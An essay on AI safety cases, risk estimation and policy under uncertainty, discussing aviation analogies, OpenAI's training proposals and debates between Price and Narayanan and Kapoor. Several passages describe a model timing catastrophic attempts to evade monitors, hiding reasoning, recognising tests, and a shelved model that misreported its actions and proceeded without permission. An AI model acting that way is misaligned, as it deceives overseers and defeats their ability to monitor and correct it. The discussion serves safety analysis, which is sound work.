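A safety case for a driverless taxi might include the claim that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps into the road ahead. Tests showing that its sensors detect pedestrians 50 metres away would be evidence for this, but the developer would also have to explain why 50 metres is enough. A human driver at 30 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, so the claim is plausible at that speed in good conditions. The claim may be false on ice or at 60 mph, so the safety case has to include limits on where and how fast the taxi can drive.

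Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that they also draw a boundary between the parts of the system the designer is responsible for and everything else. Long doubts that anyone knows how to set the limits or the boundary for advanced AI without first solving difficult scientific problems. Nobody can list the tasks that people will give to an AGI the way a taxi company can list the streets its cars use. If an AI agent writes software that thousands of companies install, it is also unclear whether that software belongs inside the boundary. So a safety case is easiest to write for narrow AI. A developer could restrict a general model to a few uses and write a case for each, but would lose much of the benefit of a general model.

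Some developers want the argument for a system's safety to include a numerical estimate of risk. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early paper on applying the method to AI, shows how developers can use a diagram to break the main claim into smaller ones, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities.

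For example, a developer might claim that a model has at most a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and at most a 0.1% chance of causing one by acting on its own. The total chance is then at most 0.3%, whether or not the two dangers are related. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is riskier, because the failures may be related. If a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic and monitors miss 5% of attempts, multiplying gives a 0.05% chance that an attempt gets past them. But the chance is 1% if the model makes the attempt only when it can tell that the monitors will miss it.

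A safety case's argument may also contain a mistake. Suppose it concludes that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make this general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A very small probability is only as believable as the argument behind it, and arguments about AI have been tested much less than those about nuclear reactors.

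Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. An aircraft maker also tests its planes, but it bases its safety case on decisions made throughout their design and keeps updating the case until the last plane retires. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a document only confirms what a company has already decided. They also found an AI safety case that presented a claim and evidence but no argument connecting them.

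This criticism is persuasive, particularly because testing provides only weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But AI developers have no tested theory for predicting how a design decision, such as a change in training data, will affect a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

#### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

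The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. During training, developers should avoid rewarding a model that cheats. The programs that grade the model should not see its written reasoning, so that it does not learn to hide anything there. Developers should measure how often the model recognises tests and stop if the rate exceeds a set level. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the barriers around it, store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, and set up monitors that pause a run automatically.

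The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues because it starts during training. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's use by OpenAI's staff or customers. They also describe good practice more than they set out an argument that a model is safe, so a company could follow all of them and still not know how likely a catastrophe was.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less sure how the model will behave. Once staff and customers have access, it relies more on the model's good behaviour.

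OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI could decide this without knowing what level of dishonesty was safe, because it only had to compare the model with the previous one. That rule is practical, but a company that used no other could keep releasing models that were each as unsafe as the last. thezvi thought that OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if it fully carried them out, but might still not be enough.

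### Who has to prove what

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts err in the other direction and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both cases, who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Price concludes that people who want to disregard the danger of AI should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

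Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in its rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true rate was about one in 100. Price suggests that the risk from AI should be lower than that of a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many trials of AGI, so governments that made Price's figure a condition for building it would in effect be banning it.

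Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

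In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of existential risk from AI as guesses. If they are right, Price's reply to the objection fails, because it depends on those estimates. They also demand that governments justify restrictions with reasons the public can check. This demand is strongest when a restriction hurts some people more than others. Their example is a ban on publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download, which would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on such models. A government would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justifies their loss.

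Price discusses which warnings people may dismiss, while Narayanan and Kapoor discuss which laws a government may pass. A government could take a warning seriously without banning anything, by paying for research or requiring companies to report incidents. The two positions conflict over expensive restrictions. Price seems right that a lack of proof is no reason to do nothing, but that doesn't show that any particular restriction would help.

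Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would be one example, because criminals attack them too. A reader replied that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Better protection would pass that test too, but it might be far from enough. Choosing only policies that help at every estimate rules out any measure that is worth taking only if the danger is large.

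### The decision with numbers

Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". According to the report, the dilemma could be less severe if companies agree in advance to take certain measures when new evidence of risk appears, as with capability thresholds, or provide evidence of safety before a release, as with safety cases.

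Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss 1,000 times as large as its cost. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is more than 0.1%. The estimates of the probability of extinction from different reference classes ran from about 0.01% to 17%. The precaution would save, on average, a tenth of its cost at the bottom of that range and 170 times its cost at the top. The evidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to take it.

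For cheaper or more expensive precautions, the same range can be enough:

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the probability exceeds | Result for estimates from 0.01% to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% | Worth taking at every estimate |
| 1 | 0.1% | Depends on the estimate |
| 50 | 5% | Depends on the estimate |
| 200 | 20% | Not worth taking at any estimate |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour the kind of policy in the first row. The second row requires a rule for acting under uncertainty. One rule is to take a weighted average of the estimates. Even with 99% of the weight on the lowest estimate and 1% on the highest, the average probability is about 0.18%, which is high enough to justify the precaution. Another rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. That maximum is 0.9 for taking the precaution and 169 for refusing it, so this rule also favours taking it.

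Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the existence of a 17% estimate is no reason to give it weight. If it were, anyone could change a policy by publishing a large enough number. This is a serious objection to averaging, and it applies to regret too, because the highest estimate determines the largest possible regret. But the precaution is a bad choice only if the probability is below 0.1%, and people who refuse it because they have no trustworthy estimate are still acting as if the probability were that low. The calculation doesn't establish who is right, but it shows how confident those who refuse would need to be.

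The other numbers are just as open to dispute. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the precaution is worth taking at every estimate in the range. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives, which would make any precaution worthwhile at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this as a basis for policy. A precaution can also do more harm than it appears to, because slower AI development might delay new medicines.

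The calculation also assumes that the precaution works. If it prevented only a tenth of the expected loss, the probability would have to exceed 1% to justify it. If a restriction made a disaster more likely by moving development to less careful companies, it would not be worth imposing at any probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a given policy would change the probability of doom, and can't learn this from the probability alone.

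Governments can also wait, and the value of waiting depends on how likely a warning is to come in time. Suppose there is a 1% probability of a loss of 1,000, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent it, whether taken now or after a warning. If a real danger would give warning in time 95% of the time, waiting costs about 0.5 on average, so it is better than acting now. If it would do so only half the time, waiting costs about 5. The two options cost the same when warnings are about 90% reliable, or about 99% reliable if the probability of the loss is 10%. Barak expects visible failures long before a catastrophe, so he has more reason to wait than Yudkowsky and Soares do, even if all three gave the same probability of disaster.
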